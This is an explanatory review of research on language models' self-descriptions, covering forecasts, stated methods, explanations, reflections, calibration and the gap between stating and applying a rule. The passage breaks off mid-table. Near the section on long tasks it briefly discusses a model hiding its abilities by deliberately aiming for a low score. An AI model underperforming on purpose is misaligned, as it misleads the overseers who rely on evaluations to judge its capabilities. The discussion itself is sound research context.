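# How language models describe their own problem-solving, and how those descriptions relate to success

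## What does it mean for a language model to describe its own problem-solving?

A language model is a computer program that generates text, including text about its own work. Before it tackles a problem, a model can state how it will proceed and how likely it is to succeed. Afterwards it can explain how it reached its answer or what went wrong. We call such statements self-descriptions. Their accuracy matters to users, who may rely on the model's stated confidence when deciding whether to act on an answer. It also matters to engineers, because some systems put a model's notes on a failed attempt into its next prompt and let it try again. We can therefore ask whether a self-description matches what the model does, and whether it predicts success on the task or even helps to bring it about.

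### How a model produces text

At each step, the model takes in all the text so far, called its context, and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Software picks one token, often with some randomness, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. Repeating this hundreds or thousands of times produces a whole answer. The model's parameters, the numbers set by training, stay the same throughout. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes a model as a function that takes a prompt and returns an answer, with no memory between calls. A chatbot seems to remember a conversation because the program around the model, which the textbook calls the harness, copies the earlier exchanges into each new prompt.

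Many models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Jason Wei and colleagues showed in 2022 that models do better at arithmetic and commonsense problems when prompted for the working as well as the result. *Reflect, Retry, Reward* (Bensal, Jamil and colleagues, 2025) builds on this finding in its experiments with written reflection.

Working of this kind can matter because everything the model writes becomes input to what it writes next. If the words "all four numbers must appear" are in the context, they affect the probabilities of every later token, as do false statements and padding. An explanation written after an answer is also new text, generated from a context that already contains the answer. Nothing in this process guarantees that the explanation will match the computation that produced the answer.

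### One puzzle, four kinds of self-description

Bensal and colleagues use an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown. In one of their samples, the task is to make 76 from the numbers 4, 73, 4 and 23 with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The prompt allows each number to be used only once. Their checking program also requires that every number appear, which the prompt only implies.

Suppose a model's first attempt is 4 × (23 − 4) = 76. The total is right, but the checker rejects the attempt because it leaves out 73. The model writes a note about the omission, then tries (4 × 23 − 73) × 4 = 76. This works because 4 × 23 = 92, 92 − 73 = 19, and 19 × 4 = 76. The puzzle is real, but the attempts and the statements in the table are made up for illustration.

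| Kind | When it comes | What a model might write | What to check it against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Before or during the attempt | "I have about a 60% chance of solving this." | How often the model succeeds when it gives that figure |
| Stated method | Usually before the attempt | "Split 76 into 4 × 19 and build each factor." | The working that follows, and whether the method suits the puzzle |
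| Explanation | After an answer | "I saw that 76 is 4 × 19 and that 23 − 4 is 19." | Evidence about what in fact produced the answer |
| Reflection | After an attempt, usually before another | "My equation leaves out 73. All four numbers have to appear." | The attempt itself and the rules of the puzzle |

The reflection is about the failed equation. Anyone who reads the equation can see that 73 is missing, so a reflection can be correct without any special access to the model's workings. The explanation is about the process that produced the answer, which the text doesn't show. The model may have factored 76, or it may have produced 4 × (23 − 4) because similar expressions were common in its training data, and only afterwards come up with the explanation about factors. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it identifies what actually produced the answer, and even one that sounds sensible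 can be completely unfaithful.

A false description can also be useful. Suppose the note had read, "I multiplied by 73 by mistake; next time, subtract it." That would misdescribe the first attempt, in which 73 never appeared, but it would still be good advice because the solution does subtract 73.

Psychology offers some precedent for studying such statements separately. In *Metamemory*, Nelson and Narens (1990) distinguish predictions from confidence in an answer already given. They note that three kinds of prediction are not highly correlated with each other: how easy something will be to learn, how well one has learned it, and whether one knows something one cannot currently recall. A person who is good at one kind may not be good at another. It would be rash to assume that these abilities are more closely related in language models.

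### Metacognition, strictly and loosely

Psychologists call this metacognition, which means monitoring one's own thinking and using the result to steer it. The developmental psychologist John Flavell set it out as a field of study in 1979. AI researchers rely heavily on Nelson and Narens, who divide the mind into an object-level, which does the task, and a meta-level, which holds a model of the object-level. In monitoring, information about how the task is going passes from the object-level to the meta-level. In control, the meta-level acts on the object-level, for instance by starting, continuing or stopping an activity. Nelson and Narens compare monitoring to listening through a telephone handset and control to speaking into it. Speaking doesn't tell you what is happening at the other end, so control depends on monitoring for that information.

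One of their examples shows how the two interact in people. Nelson and a colleague told college students to study each item until they were sure they would recall it perfectly on a test. The students then recalled 49% of the items. They controlled their own study time, presumably relying on a feeling of mastery that was very inaccurate.

Nelson and Narens compare introspection to a telescope. An early astronomer took the telescope's image as a true view of the sky, whereas a specialist in optics examines the telescope to learn where the image is accurate and where it is distorted. They want psychologists to treat a person's report about their own mind as the specialist treats the image, as data that a theory has to explain. They add that even a distorted report can matter, because a system may use its introspections as input that alters its behaviour. This is almost literally true of a language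 model, since its self-description becomes part of its context.

People monitor their own thinking using cues that can mislead them. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's article *Metacognition* gives fluency as an example. Answers that come easily are often right, but in hurried reasoning the ease can create an illusion of correctness. A person's confidence is therefore partly an inference from surface signs, and we have no reason to assume a model's forecast is anything more until someone has tested it.

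Monitoring and control can also occur separately. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026), a benchmark that applies the Nelson and Narens framework to language models, allows for a system that receives accuracy information but does not adjust, and for one that applies a blanket policy without telling its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that double-checks every equation it writes would be an example of the second. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026), which proposes criteria for evaluating models that act over many steps, treats control as the remaining problem, since models may carry signals about their own reliability and still fail to use them when choosing what to do.

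AI papers often use the word "metacognition" much more freely than this. In *Metacognition in LLMs*, a July 2026 survey, Liu, Gani and colleagues report that the concept has gained ground since 2023 but still has no clear definition, and that researchers often apply it to plain reflection and revision of outputs, which fits the psychological idea only loosely. The definitions they collect differ a good deal. Li and colleagues define metacognition as the ability to evaluate competence from internal representations. Fleig-Goldstein sets a behavioural standard for what he calls meta-reflection. When the constraints of a task change, the model must keep up its performance by changing strategy, with observable signs that it did so. Liu and colleagues take a broad view to cover the field, but warn against confusing metacognition with simple reflection.

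The position paper *Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance* (2026) sets a stricter standard, counting monitoring as metacognitive only when its result is available for later evaluation or control. By that standard, a forecast of 60% that sits unused in a log file is a diagnostic reading, but it would qualify if a low figure led the model to check its equation before submitting it. This standard seems more useful for problem-solving, although it rules out much of what researchers have published as metacognition. Van Duijn and colleagues address the confusion over the term case by case, asking of each finding what the system monitors, how we know, and whether the result controls anything.

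The 76 puzzle shows why the last question matters. In Bensal and colleagues' set-up, an outside program detects the failure, the model writes the note, and the harness triggers the retry. Much of both the monitoring and the control therefore happens outside the model, and van Duijn and colleagues consider it debatable whether the model or the harness is doing the "self-reflecting".

Researchers also disagree about whether models have metacognition at all or only imitate the way people write about their thinking. Liu and colleagues judge that models are not yet capable of robust metacognition, though they allow that it can operate functionally in a language model and does not require consciousness. Most of the experiments can proceed without settling this, because researchers can measure whether a forecast is accurate or a reflection helps either way.

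### Why good descriptions and success might go together

Suppose models that write good self-descriptions also solve more puzzles. This pattern has at least four possible causes, and several can operate at once.

The least exciting explanation for a link between good descriptions and success is general ability. A model that is good at arithmetic will tend to find (4 × 23 − 73) × 4 and also to write a more precise note about the missing 73, even if the note doesn't help it find the solution. *R³L* (2026), which trains models by having them reflect and retry, reports that a model's first attempts and its reflections both improve as it masters its environment. Liu and colleagues find that larger models generally do better on measures of metacognition, but they caution that the evidence comes from few data points. They also cite a study of digit-manipulation tasks in which, in some model families,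 the smallest reasoning models were better than the larger ones at telling their own right answers from their wrong ones. To check whether ability fully explains the link, an experimenter can test one model on equally difficult puzzles. If good descriptions then no longer go with success, the original pattern reflected differences between models, or between easy and hard puzzles.

A description might instead help because it is in the model's context. We can test this by deleting the note about 73, or replacing it with a note of the same length about some other puzzle, while keeping the rest of the context the same. If success falls, the content of the note helped. That would still not show that the model has accurate information about itself. Given the same context, a model assigns the same probabilities to the next token, so the sentence "use 73 as well" has the same effect whether the model,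 another model, or a person wrote it.

Real self-knowledge requires a description to draw on information about the model that an outside observer lacks, which researchers call privileged access. Accuracy alone cannot establish this, as *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) shows. The study trained models that handle both images and text to predict their own accuracy, then tested them on kinds of task left out of the training. Each model learned its overall level of accuracy. But comparing *other* models' average accuracy on two kinds of task correctly predicted which was harder for a given model in 94 to 98% of pairs, because most differences in difficulty are common to all the models. Models trained on their own results learned no more about these differences than models trained on another model's results. Evidence of self-knowledge would be a model predicting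 its own performance better than an observer who has other models' scores, especially where its weaknesses are unusual. For example, if a model had an odd habit of dropping the largest number, and predicted this about itself when observers with the same information did not, that would be a good sign.

Finally, the experiment may leak information to the model. Bensal and colleagues prompt for a reflection only after a failure, and the prompt tells the model that its answer was wrong. Outside information like this is a verdict, whether it comes from a checker, a test or an answer key, and it can help the model a lot. In the example, 4 × (23 − 4) does equal 76, so a model told that this answer is wrong can infer that the problem is which numbers it used. It can then work out the rule that the prompt only half-stated. A reflection that seems to show insight into a mistake may therefore be a deduction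 from the verdict.

The checker also lets the model retry the puzzles it failed. Suppose a model solves any given puzzle 30% of the time, and after each failure it tries again from the original prompt without seeing the failed attempt. This is called blind resampling. The model will solve 1 − 0.7², or 51%, of the puzzles within two tries, with no reflection. Because the system retries only known failures, the score cannot go down, as Bensal and colleagues point out about their own design. The size of the gain also depends on the puzzles. If the model solves half of them 60% of the time and never solves the other half, its average is still 30%, but two tries raise it only to 42%. An experimenter therefore has to measure this baseline on the same puzzles, using a comparison group that gets the same verdict and the same number of attempts but does not reflect. Only a gain over that group can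 be attributed to reflection.

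## Does a model that can name the right method also carry it out?

On the Countdown puzzle, a model might propose a sound plan, such as splitting 76 into 4 × 19, and then write an equation that leaves out 73. A model can be good at naming a method but bad at carrying it out, or vice versa. Experiments since 2024 have found that method names can help a model, but that models often state a rule correctly and then fail to follow it.

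### Naming a skill to find worked examples

Didolkar, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *Metacognitive Capabilities of LLMs*, asked whether GPT-4 could sort maths problems by the skills they require, and whether the labels would help it solve new ones. They used GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems. The procedure had four steps:

1. GPT-4 read each training problem and gave it one skill name, with a reason. The 7,500 MATH problems produced about 5,000 names, most of them too specific to be of use again. A question about a circle inside a triangle became "understanding_of_triangle_properties_and_circle_radius_calculation".
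2. GPT-4 grouped similar names under broader ones. This left 117 skills for MATH and 22 for GSM8K.
3. GPT-4 relabelled every training problem from the shorter list, so that the circle question now came under "understanding_of_triangles". The researchers stored the problems and their solutions under these labels.
4. Given a new problem, the model picked the skill it needed from the list. Solved examples of that skill, drawn at random, then went into the prompt ahead of the problem.

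On MATH, GPT-4 scored 53.9% with examples matched by skill and 42.2% with the standard fixed examples. It scored 50.3% with examples matched only by the dataset's own broad topic labels, such as algebra or geometry, and the same with examples chosen for their complexity. Naming specific skills therefore added only about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point gain over topic labels. On GSM8K, where GPT-4 already scored 93.0%, matching examples by skill added 1.3 points.

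The skill name here determines which examples the model sees. Didolkar and colleagues describe the labels as metacognitive knowledge, but the labels describe problems, and a model can benefit from labels it did not write. Mixtral 8x7B, a weaker model, scored 28.4% on MATH with examples matched by GPT-4's skill labels and 26.1% with examples matched by topic. This shows that the labels are useful, but not that GPT-4 knew anything about itself in particular.

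Picking the right skill did not guarantee a right answer. In one problem, GPT-4 applied the counting ideas correctly but got the number of diagonals in a hexagon wrong. In another, it used the right logarithm formula on the wrong number. Each problem had only one skill label, though competition problems often need several skills.

### Naming steps that keep coming back

A model that reasons at length often rederives the same intermediate result for each problem that needs it. In *Metacognitive Reuse*, Didolkar, Ballas and colleagues (2025) had a model turn such recurring steps into "behaviours", each with a name and a short instruction. The model solved a problem, reviewed its own working, and wrote down any behaviours that might help with similar problems. One of them, "behavior_inclusion_exclusion", is to add the probabilities of two events and subtract their overlap. On a later problem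 about the product of two dice, the model recalled this behaviour just as it was about to count a pair of fives twice.

For tests on the AIME, an American maths competition, the researchers built a handbook of 1,457 behaviours from 60 past problems. Software retrieved the 40 most relevant behaviours for each new problem and put them in the prompt. Across the MATH and AIME tests, models given behaviours wrote up to 46% fewer tokens of reasoning and were at least as accurate as without them. The prompts were longer, but a model processes input faster than it generates output.

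In another experiment, a model learned from its own earlier attempts at the same problem. Its accuracy was up to 10% higher when it used behaviours drawn from those attempts than when it critiqued and revised an attempt. But the behaviours came from sixteen attempts, while the critique-and-revise method started from one, and the model also wrote more tokens when it had behaviours. Some of the gain may be due to the extra attempts rather than to naming the behaviours.

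A third experiment by Didolkar and colleagues is harder to explain away. They trained several models on solutions that a teacher model had written with behaviours in its prompt, and others on the same teacher's ordinary solutions. Neither group saw the handbook during training or testing. The first group did better at nearly every length limit, although the two sets of training solutions were about equally accurate (44.4% and 42.7%). The students had picked up something from how the teacher worked when it was given named steps.

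### Correct definitions, wrong uses

In all of these experiments, the name brings either worked examples or an instruction into the prompt. Whether a model that can state a concept can also use it is a different question. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) starts by explaining that short exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few well-chosen questions will expose the mistake.

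Such a set of questions is called a keystone. An interpretation of a concept is a function *f* that marks every relevant statement or example as valid or invalid, and *f\** is the correct interpretation. A keystone is a minimal set of items such that any human interpretation that agrees with *f\** on the set also agrees with it everywhere else. A model has "potemkin understanding" if it agrees with *f\** on the whole keystone but differs from it elsewhere. The name comes from Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them.

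The researchers used a correct definition as the initial test of whether a model understood a concept. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The potemkin rate is the share of later questions that a model gets wrong about concepts it has defined correctly. Guessing would get half of the classification questions right, so the researchers doubled the error rate on that task so that a score of 1 would match chance.

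| Task | What the model has to do | Potemkin rate | Answers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Judge whether an example is a true case of the concept | 0.55 | About 28% |
| Generate | Produce an example that meets set constraints | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit | Change an example so that it does or does not fit the concept | 0.40 | 40% |

In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB rhyme scheme. When it was asked to write text in that scheme, it produced words that did not rhyme. It recognised that they did not rhyme when asked about the result.

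One objection is that giving a definition is too easy a test. We might not credit a student with understanding the quadratic formula until they had applied it a few times. Mancoridis and colleagues therefore simulated stricter keystones that also required several correct classifications, and found that models passing them did only modestly better on further questions. A second objection is that the tasks may be too hard for people as well. The reply to this is weaker, since it consists of examples of failures that the researchers judged a person who understood the concept would not make.

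The potemkin rate is also limited because the models defined nearly every concept correctly, so counting only those concepts excludes very few cases. This makes the rate close to the plain error rate on the three tasks. It shows that defining a concept is much easier for these models than using it, but it is little help in judging whether a model does better on the concepts it can define than on those it cannot.

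A separate test measured inconsistency by having each model produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then judge in a new query whether its output fit the concept. On a scale where 0 is perfect agreement and 1 is chance, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.04. Yet DeepSeek-R1 got 52% of its editing questions wrong, and no model in the study did worse on them. Models can therefore be self-consistent and still misapply a concept.

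### The right calculation, then the wrong action

When a model defines a concept in one query and uses it in another, it may interpret the concept differently each time. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied a case where the method and the action appear in the same response. They gave Google's Gemma2 27B a set of buttons with different average payouts and 50 presses to collect as much reward as it could. Doing well requires trying unfamiliar buttons before settling on one.

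A standard solution, the upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm, scores each button by adding its average reward so far to a bonus that is larger for buttons pressed less often. The player presses the button with the highest score. The researchers told the model to write out this algorithm, calculate the scores and act on them. They counted the reasoning as correct if it gave the highest score to the right button.

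The model's reasoning was correct 87% of the time. Even when it was correct, the model often pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried (58%) instead of the one that came out best in its own calculation (21%). Schmied and colleagues call this the knowing-doing gap. The paper's introduction gives the first figure as 64%, but the conclusion is the same.

In another of their experiments, every button was tried once at the start, and the 27B model then came close to the performance of the UCB algorithm. It could evidently choose well among options it had evidence about, and its main weakness was in trying new ones.

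The researchers fine-tuned the smaller 2B and 9B versions on their own reasoning, reinforcing whatever led to higher payouts. Both then lost less reward relative to the best strategy, and the 2B model tried more of the buttons. This suggests that practice can improve how well a model acts, although the 87% figure comes from the 27B model, which did not have this training. All of these models are small or medium-sized and from an older generation.

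### Stated rules and the grids that go with them

Puzzles in the style of ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, let researchers compare a solver's stated rule directly with its output. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a transformation, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) used 480 puzzles from ConceptARC, a simpler set built around ideas such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each had to give a rule in words and a finished grid.

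The team sorted the rules by hand into three groups: those that captured the intended idea, those that fitted the examples in an unintended way, and those that did not fit the examples. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to output the colour in the middle of a row. Claude received the colours as numbers, and its rule was to find the values that occurred least often and return the second smallest of them, which happened to give the right answer.

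When o3 received the puzzles as text, it got about as many grids right as people did (76% against 73%). But it gave an unintended or incorrect rule for about 27% of its correct grids, compared with about 7% for people. The human figure is uncertain because about 19% of the rules people gave with correct grids could not be classified. People also saw pictures rather than numbers, so they could not exploit the numbering.

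With images, by contrast, o3 and Gemini gave the intended rule more often than the right grid. o3 gave the rule for 40.0% of puzzles but the right grid for only 29.2%. For Gemini, the figures were 23.5% and 5.8%. Many of these failures involved misreading the picture, such as getting the grid size wrong or putting an object slightly out of place. A model can therefore find the right method and still fail because it applies the method to a misread picture.

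Beger and colleagues judged that a model's rule described its grid in over 90% of cases, whether the grid was right or wrong, so neither result means that the models ignored their own rules. In the text puzzles, the usual problem was that a model followed a rule the designers had not intended, which can work on one grid and fail on the next. The agreement between rule and grid also doesn't show whether the rule describes the computation inside the model. The rules were not very stable either, staying in the same group across three runs of the same puzzles in only about 55% of cases.

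### Results on newer models

The three models in that study are now old, and later ones do much better on ARC puzzles. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, tested whether the gap between stating and using has closed as well. They gave five models, among them Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the 400 public training puzzles from the original ARC, now called ARC-AGI-1. Besides solving each puzzle in the usual way, a model had to use its rule in five others:

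- write a program that carries out the rule
- judge whether each of five new pairs of grids follows it
- make up a new pair that follows it
- repair a pair that breaks it
- work backwards from an output to a possible input

The models solved 63% to 89% of the puzzles in the usual way, but passed all five of the other tests on only 21% to 58% of them. The drop was 25 to 52 percentage points, depending on the model.

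Some of this drop comes from requiring a model to pass all five tests. A model that passed each test 90% of the time, independently, would pass all five only 59% of the time. Each test also began in a new context, so the model had to infer the rule again, and its performance varied from run to run. GPT-5.4 passed all five tests on 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 puzzles were in both sets. Beger and colleagues therefore separately examined cases where a model had written a correct program, and found that models frequently contradicted the rule even then. A correct program is stronger evidence of understanding than a correct definition of a familiar concept, because the program has to work on many new grids and the model cannot recite it from a textbook.

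At least some of these models had probably seen the public puzzles in training. On 50 new handmade puzzles, the models passed all five tests only 1% to 8% of the time. The designers estimate that the new puzzles are somewhat harder than the originals, which would explain part of the drop. The researchers ran most models at low reasoning effort to save money, so the models might do better at higher settings.

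Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, checked consistency more simply, by giving models ten test grids for each puzzle instead of one or a few. The best of the open-weight models they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of individual grids right, but every model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. A single correct grid is therefore weak evidence that a model has a rule it can apply reliably, whatever rule it states.

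### Why stating and doing come apart

A model can state the right rule and still give a wrong answer, partly because applying the rule takes many correct steps. The rule may fit in one sentence, but a 10 × 10 grid has 100 cells, and one wrong cell makes the answer wrong. If a model got each cell right 99% of the time, independently, it would produce a perfect grid only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). Real errors are not independent, but a model using a correct method still has many chances to make a mistake in a long output.

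Models are also likely to have seen the definitions in training. Textbooks and websites repeatedly explain rhyme schemes and Pareto optimality in similar words, and a model trained on them can reproduce the explanation. It has no such text to reproduce when it writes a new poem under unusual constraints. This helps to explain the results on literary and economic concepts, but not those on ARC puzzles, where the model has to work out the rule from the examples.

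A stated method makes some continuations more probable, but the model may not follow it, because everything else in the context also affects the output. Schmied and colleagues showed how strong this effect can be by filling a prompt with repetitions of one action. The smallest Gemma2 model then chose that action up to 96% of the time, regardless of its reward. The 27B model was largely unaffected by the repetition, but it still favoured whichever action had given the best reward so far. In Nelson and Narens's terms, a correct calculation that does not change the next action is monitoring without control.

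How a model represents a problem internally may also affect whether it carries out the right method. Mondorf and colleagues found that models' internal representations of ARC puzzles grouped by operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, rather than mainly by concepts such as "inside and outside", which determine *which* objects to change. A model organised in this way might get the operation right but apply it to the wrong objects, though the study did not test whether this organisation causes such errors.

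### When people name the kind of problem

People also solve problems without being able to say much about how. Nasvytis and Fan (2026), in *Leveraging Speech to Identify Signatures of Insight and Transfer in Problem Solving*, asked 189 people to think aloud while solving five matchstick puzzles. Each puzzle was a false equation in Roman numerals that moving one stick would make true. A classic example is IV = III + III, which is solved by moving the I to the other side of the V. One group got five puzzles that all needed the same kind of move, while the other got puzzles that each needed a different kind.

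The first group improved from 32% correct on the first puzzle to 75% on the fifth, while the second group stayed between 32% and 39%. People in the first group also began to name the kind of puzzle or say that it was like an earlier one. Such remarks rose from 0.3% of what they said during the first puzzle they solved to 2.1% during the ones they solved afterwards, but did not increase in the second group.

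The naming came after the first solution, so it cannot have produced that solution. It may have helped with later puzzles, but the study does not show this. Only the first group had a recurring kind of puzzle to name, and the study compared groups, not individuals, so we cannot tell whether the people who named it were the ones who improved. Even in that group, only about one remark in fifty named the type, which suggests that people often reused a solution without saying what kind it was.

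In the 2024 experiment, GPT-4 named a skill before it tried the problem. The behaviour handbook is closer to what people did, since the model solved problems first and then named what it had used. Nasvytis and Fan propose testing whether encouraging people to abstract from a solution makes them more likely to reuse it.

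## Can a model tell in advance whether it will succeed?

If a model gives itself a 60% chance of solving the 76 puzzle and then fails, the forecast may still have been good, because a model with a 60% chance should fail four times in ten. Researchers therefore collect forecasts on hundreds of tasks and compare them with the results.

### What makes a forecast good

A model is well calibrated if its forecasts match its success rate, so that it solves about 80% of the tasks it gives an 80% chance of solving. It discriminates well if it gives higher forecasts to the tasks it solves than to those it fails. A model can be well calibrated without discriminating well, and vice versa.

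A model that forecasts a 90% chance of success on every task but solves only half of them is badly calibrated, and its forecasts don't help in choosing between tasks. A second model also solves half of its tasks, but forecasts 95% for those it solves and 85% for those it fails. Its average forecast is still 90%, so it is just as overconfident overall, but its forecasts perfectly separate successes from failures. The table also includes a model that solves half of its tasks and forecasts 50% for every one. It is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts don't show which tasks it will solve.

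| Forecasts (each model solves half its tasks) | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 90% for every task | 0.40 | 0.5 |
| 95% for successes, 85% for failures | 0.45 | 1.0 |
| 50% for every task | 0 | 0.5 |

To find the calibration error, researchers group tasks with similar forecasts, measure the gap between forecast and success rate in each group, and average the gaps. The model that forecasts 95% on tasks it solves and 85% on tasks it fails is 5 points too low on the first group and 85 points too high on the second, for an average of 45 points. By this measure it does worse than the model that forecasts 90% for every task.

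AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen solved task had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failed task, with a tie counting as half. Only the order of the forecasts matters, so lowering all of them by 40 points would leave the AUROC unchanged.

Poor calibration is easier for a user to correct than confidence estimates that don't distinguish success from failure. If a model reports 95% confidence when it succeeds and 85% when it fails, a user can learn this pattern from its results on similar tasks. If it reports 90% confidence on every task, past results can't help the user tell from its confidence which tasks will succeed.

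### Early forecasts from a trained predictor

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. In one experiment, a model proposed an answer and then judged whether it was true or false. Larger models were generally better at this, and their probabilities were fairly well calibrated if the prompt included examples. But the model was judging an answer it had already given, which is easier than predicting whether it will succeed at a task it has yet to attempt.

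Kadavath and colleagues added an output to the model and trained it to predict, from the question alone, whether the model would answer correctly. They had the model answer each training question 30 times and counted how often it was right. After training on trivia, the largest model reached an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions. Without further training, it scored 0.93 on arithmetic, 0.69 on writing Python functions and 0.61 on completing stories. Its forecasts on these new tasks were often poorly calibrated, mostly because they were too low. Training on all four kinds of task raised the AUROC for story completion to 0.85.

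These results show that a model can learn to predict whether it will succeed, but this skill only partly transfers to unfamiliar tasks. Kadavath and colleagues note that the predictor may have learned how hard questions are in general rather than which ones this particular model can answer.

### Forecasts in plain words

Most users can't add a trained predictor to a model, but they can ask the model to estimate its chance of success. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested such estimates in models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families. Each model estimated, as a percentage, its chance of solving each of 1,140 Python tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark in a single attempt. The prompt told the model not to solve the task yet and warned that predicting success and then failing would be a serious mistake. The model then attempted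 the task in a separate query. The researchers turned off extended reasoning because a model could otherwise have solved the task in its hidden reasoning before giving its estimate.

Every model predicted that it would solve more tasks than it did, though most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they wouldn't. More capable Llama and GPT models were no less overconfident than weaker ones in the same family, and no better at telling the two kinds of task apart. Among Claude models, overconfidence fell steadily as general capability rose, and the ability to tell them apart seemed to improve, but most Claude models were still worse at this than several Llama and GPT models. The newest models in the study, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025, so current models may not be overconfident to the same degree.

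### Forecasts when failure costs money

Barkan and colleagues also offered each model nine programming contracts in a row. For each contract, the model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. An accepted contract earned the model $1 if its code passed the tests and lost it $1 if not. The record of earlier contracts stayed in the model's context. The model could solve half of the tasks, so on average it would break even by accepting every contract and earn 50 cents per contract with perfect foresight.

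All the models remained overconfident after repeated failures. GPT-4.1 hardly lowered its forecasts, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted only about half of the contracts by the fifth offer, and its profit rose. Profits also rose for the other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5, but the larger Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's AUROC did not improve over the nine contracts. Declining contracts at random would have earned it nothing, so it must have turned down more of the contracts it would have failed. It could already tell to some extent which contracts it would fail, but had been accepting too many to benefit.

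The researchers then checked whether the models' decisions made sense given their forecasts. At each level of earnings, they looked for a cut-off above which the model accepted contracts and below which it declined them. These cut-offs predicted nearly all the decisions. The models were also risk-averse: they declined some contracts that would have been profitable on average if their forecasts had been right. Their main problem was therefore that the forecasts were too high. However, the prompt required the forecast and the decision in a single line, with the forecast first. The decision may have followed the forecast so closely because the model had just written it.

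### Forecasts during a long task

A model working through a long task gathers evidence about its progress, so its forecasts of success should become more accurate. Barkan and colleagues tested this on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which a model has to fix a fault in a real code repository. The model could run up to 70 commands, and it estimated its chance of success after each one and again after submitting its work.

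All ten of the OpenAI and Anthropic set-ups tested were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in this test, became much less overconfident. In four of the ten set-ups, the final estimate was significantly better than the first at separating successes from failures.

The Sonnet models at first got better at telling the tasks they would solve from those they would fail, then became worse at it than when they started. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would solve, which set these apart from the failures. It then rose slowly on tasks they would fail, and the gap shrank. Several Sonnet models were again much better at telling successes from failures when asked about the finished work.

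Barkan and colleagues point out that these weaknesses limit some risks from AI. To hide its abilities by aiming for a particular low score, a model would need to predict which questions it could answer. An overconfident model would score below its target, perhaps noticeably. They add that calibration could improve quickly in future models.

### Allowing for ability at the task

Comparing AUROCs between models can be misleading, because a model that is better at a task may find it easier to judge its own answers. If only a few items are unclear to a model, it can easily tell which of its answers are doubtful. A model that is close to guessing on every item has much less information for telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

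*Measuring the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) argues that AI researchers should adopt a measure from psychology called the M-ratio. It starts with d′, which measures how well someone tells two kinds of item apart. If a model calls 84% of positive sentences positive, but also 16% of negative ones, its d′ is about 2. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the model's pattern of confidence ratings. The M-ratio is meta-d′ divided by d′, so if this model's meta-d′ were 1.4, its M-ratio would be 0.7. A ratio below 1 means that the confidence ratings use only part of the information that went into the answers.

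Servajean and Servajean asked GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 to judge whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. The models rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5, and their M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90. GPT-5 was clearly better at the missing-"the" task, with a d′ more than twice that of either other model, but the differences in M-ratio were too uncertain to show that it was also better at judging its own answers.

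These ratings concern answers rather than forecasts, and the method doesn't extend easily to open-ended work such as coding. The choice of measure can also change how models rank. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which AUROC and the M-ratio ranked the same models in opposite orders. They also report that when models rate their confidence from 0 to 100, over three quarters of the ratings fall on three values, and that a scale from 0 to 20 gives more informative ratings.

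### Using forecasts to decide when to try again

An imperfect forecast can still be useful if it shows where extra effort is worthwhile. Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, built a "metacognitive harness" to make use of this. It works as follows:

1. The model gives a gut feeling, from 0 to 1, that it knows how to solve the problem. The prompt forbids any calculation.
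2. The model solves the problem, rates its confidence in the answer from 0 to 1, and gives a reason.
3. A small classifier uses the two scores to decide whether to trust the answer. The researchers train it beforehand on the model's scores and results for 100 other problems.
4. If the classifier doesn't trust the answer, the model tries again with a different method, up to four attempts in all. It sees its earlier answers, scores and reasons, but not its earlier working.
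5. If there are several attempts, a separate query to the model picks one. This query contains the working and the answers, but not the scores.

The harness never receives feedback on whether an answer is correct, so it may retry right answers as well as wrong ones. Cao and colleagues tested it with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 1,859 questions in expert-level science, programming and visual reasoning, and compared it with other ways of using more computation.

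| Method | Accuracy | Average attempts | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
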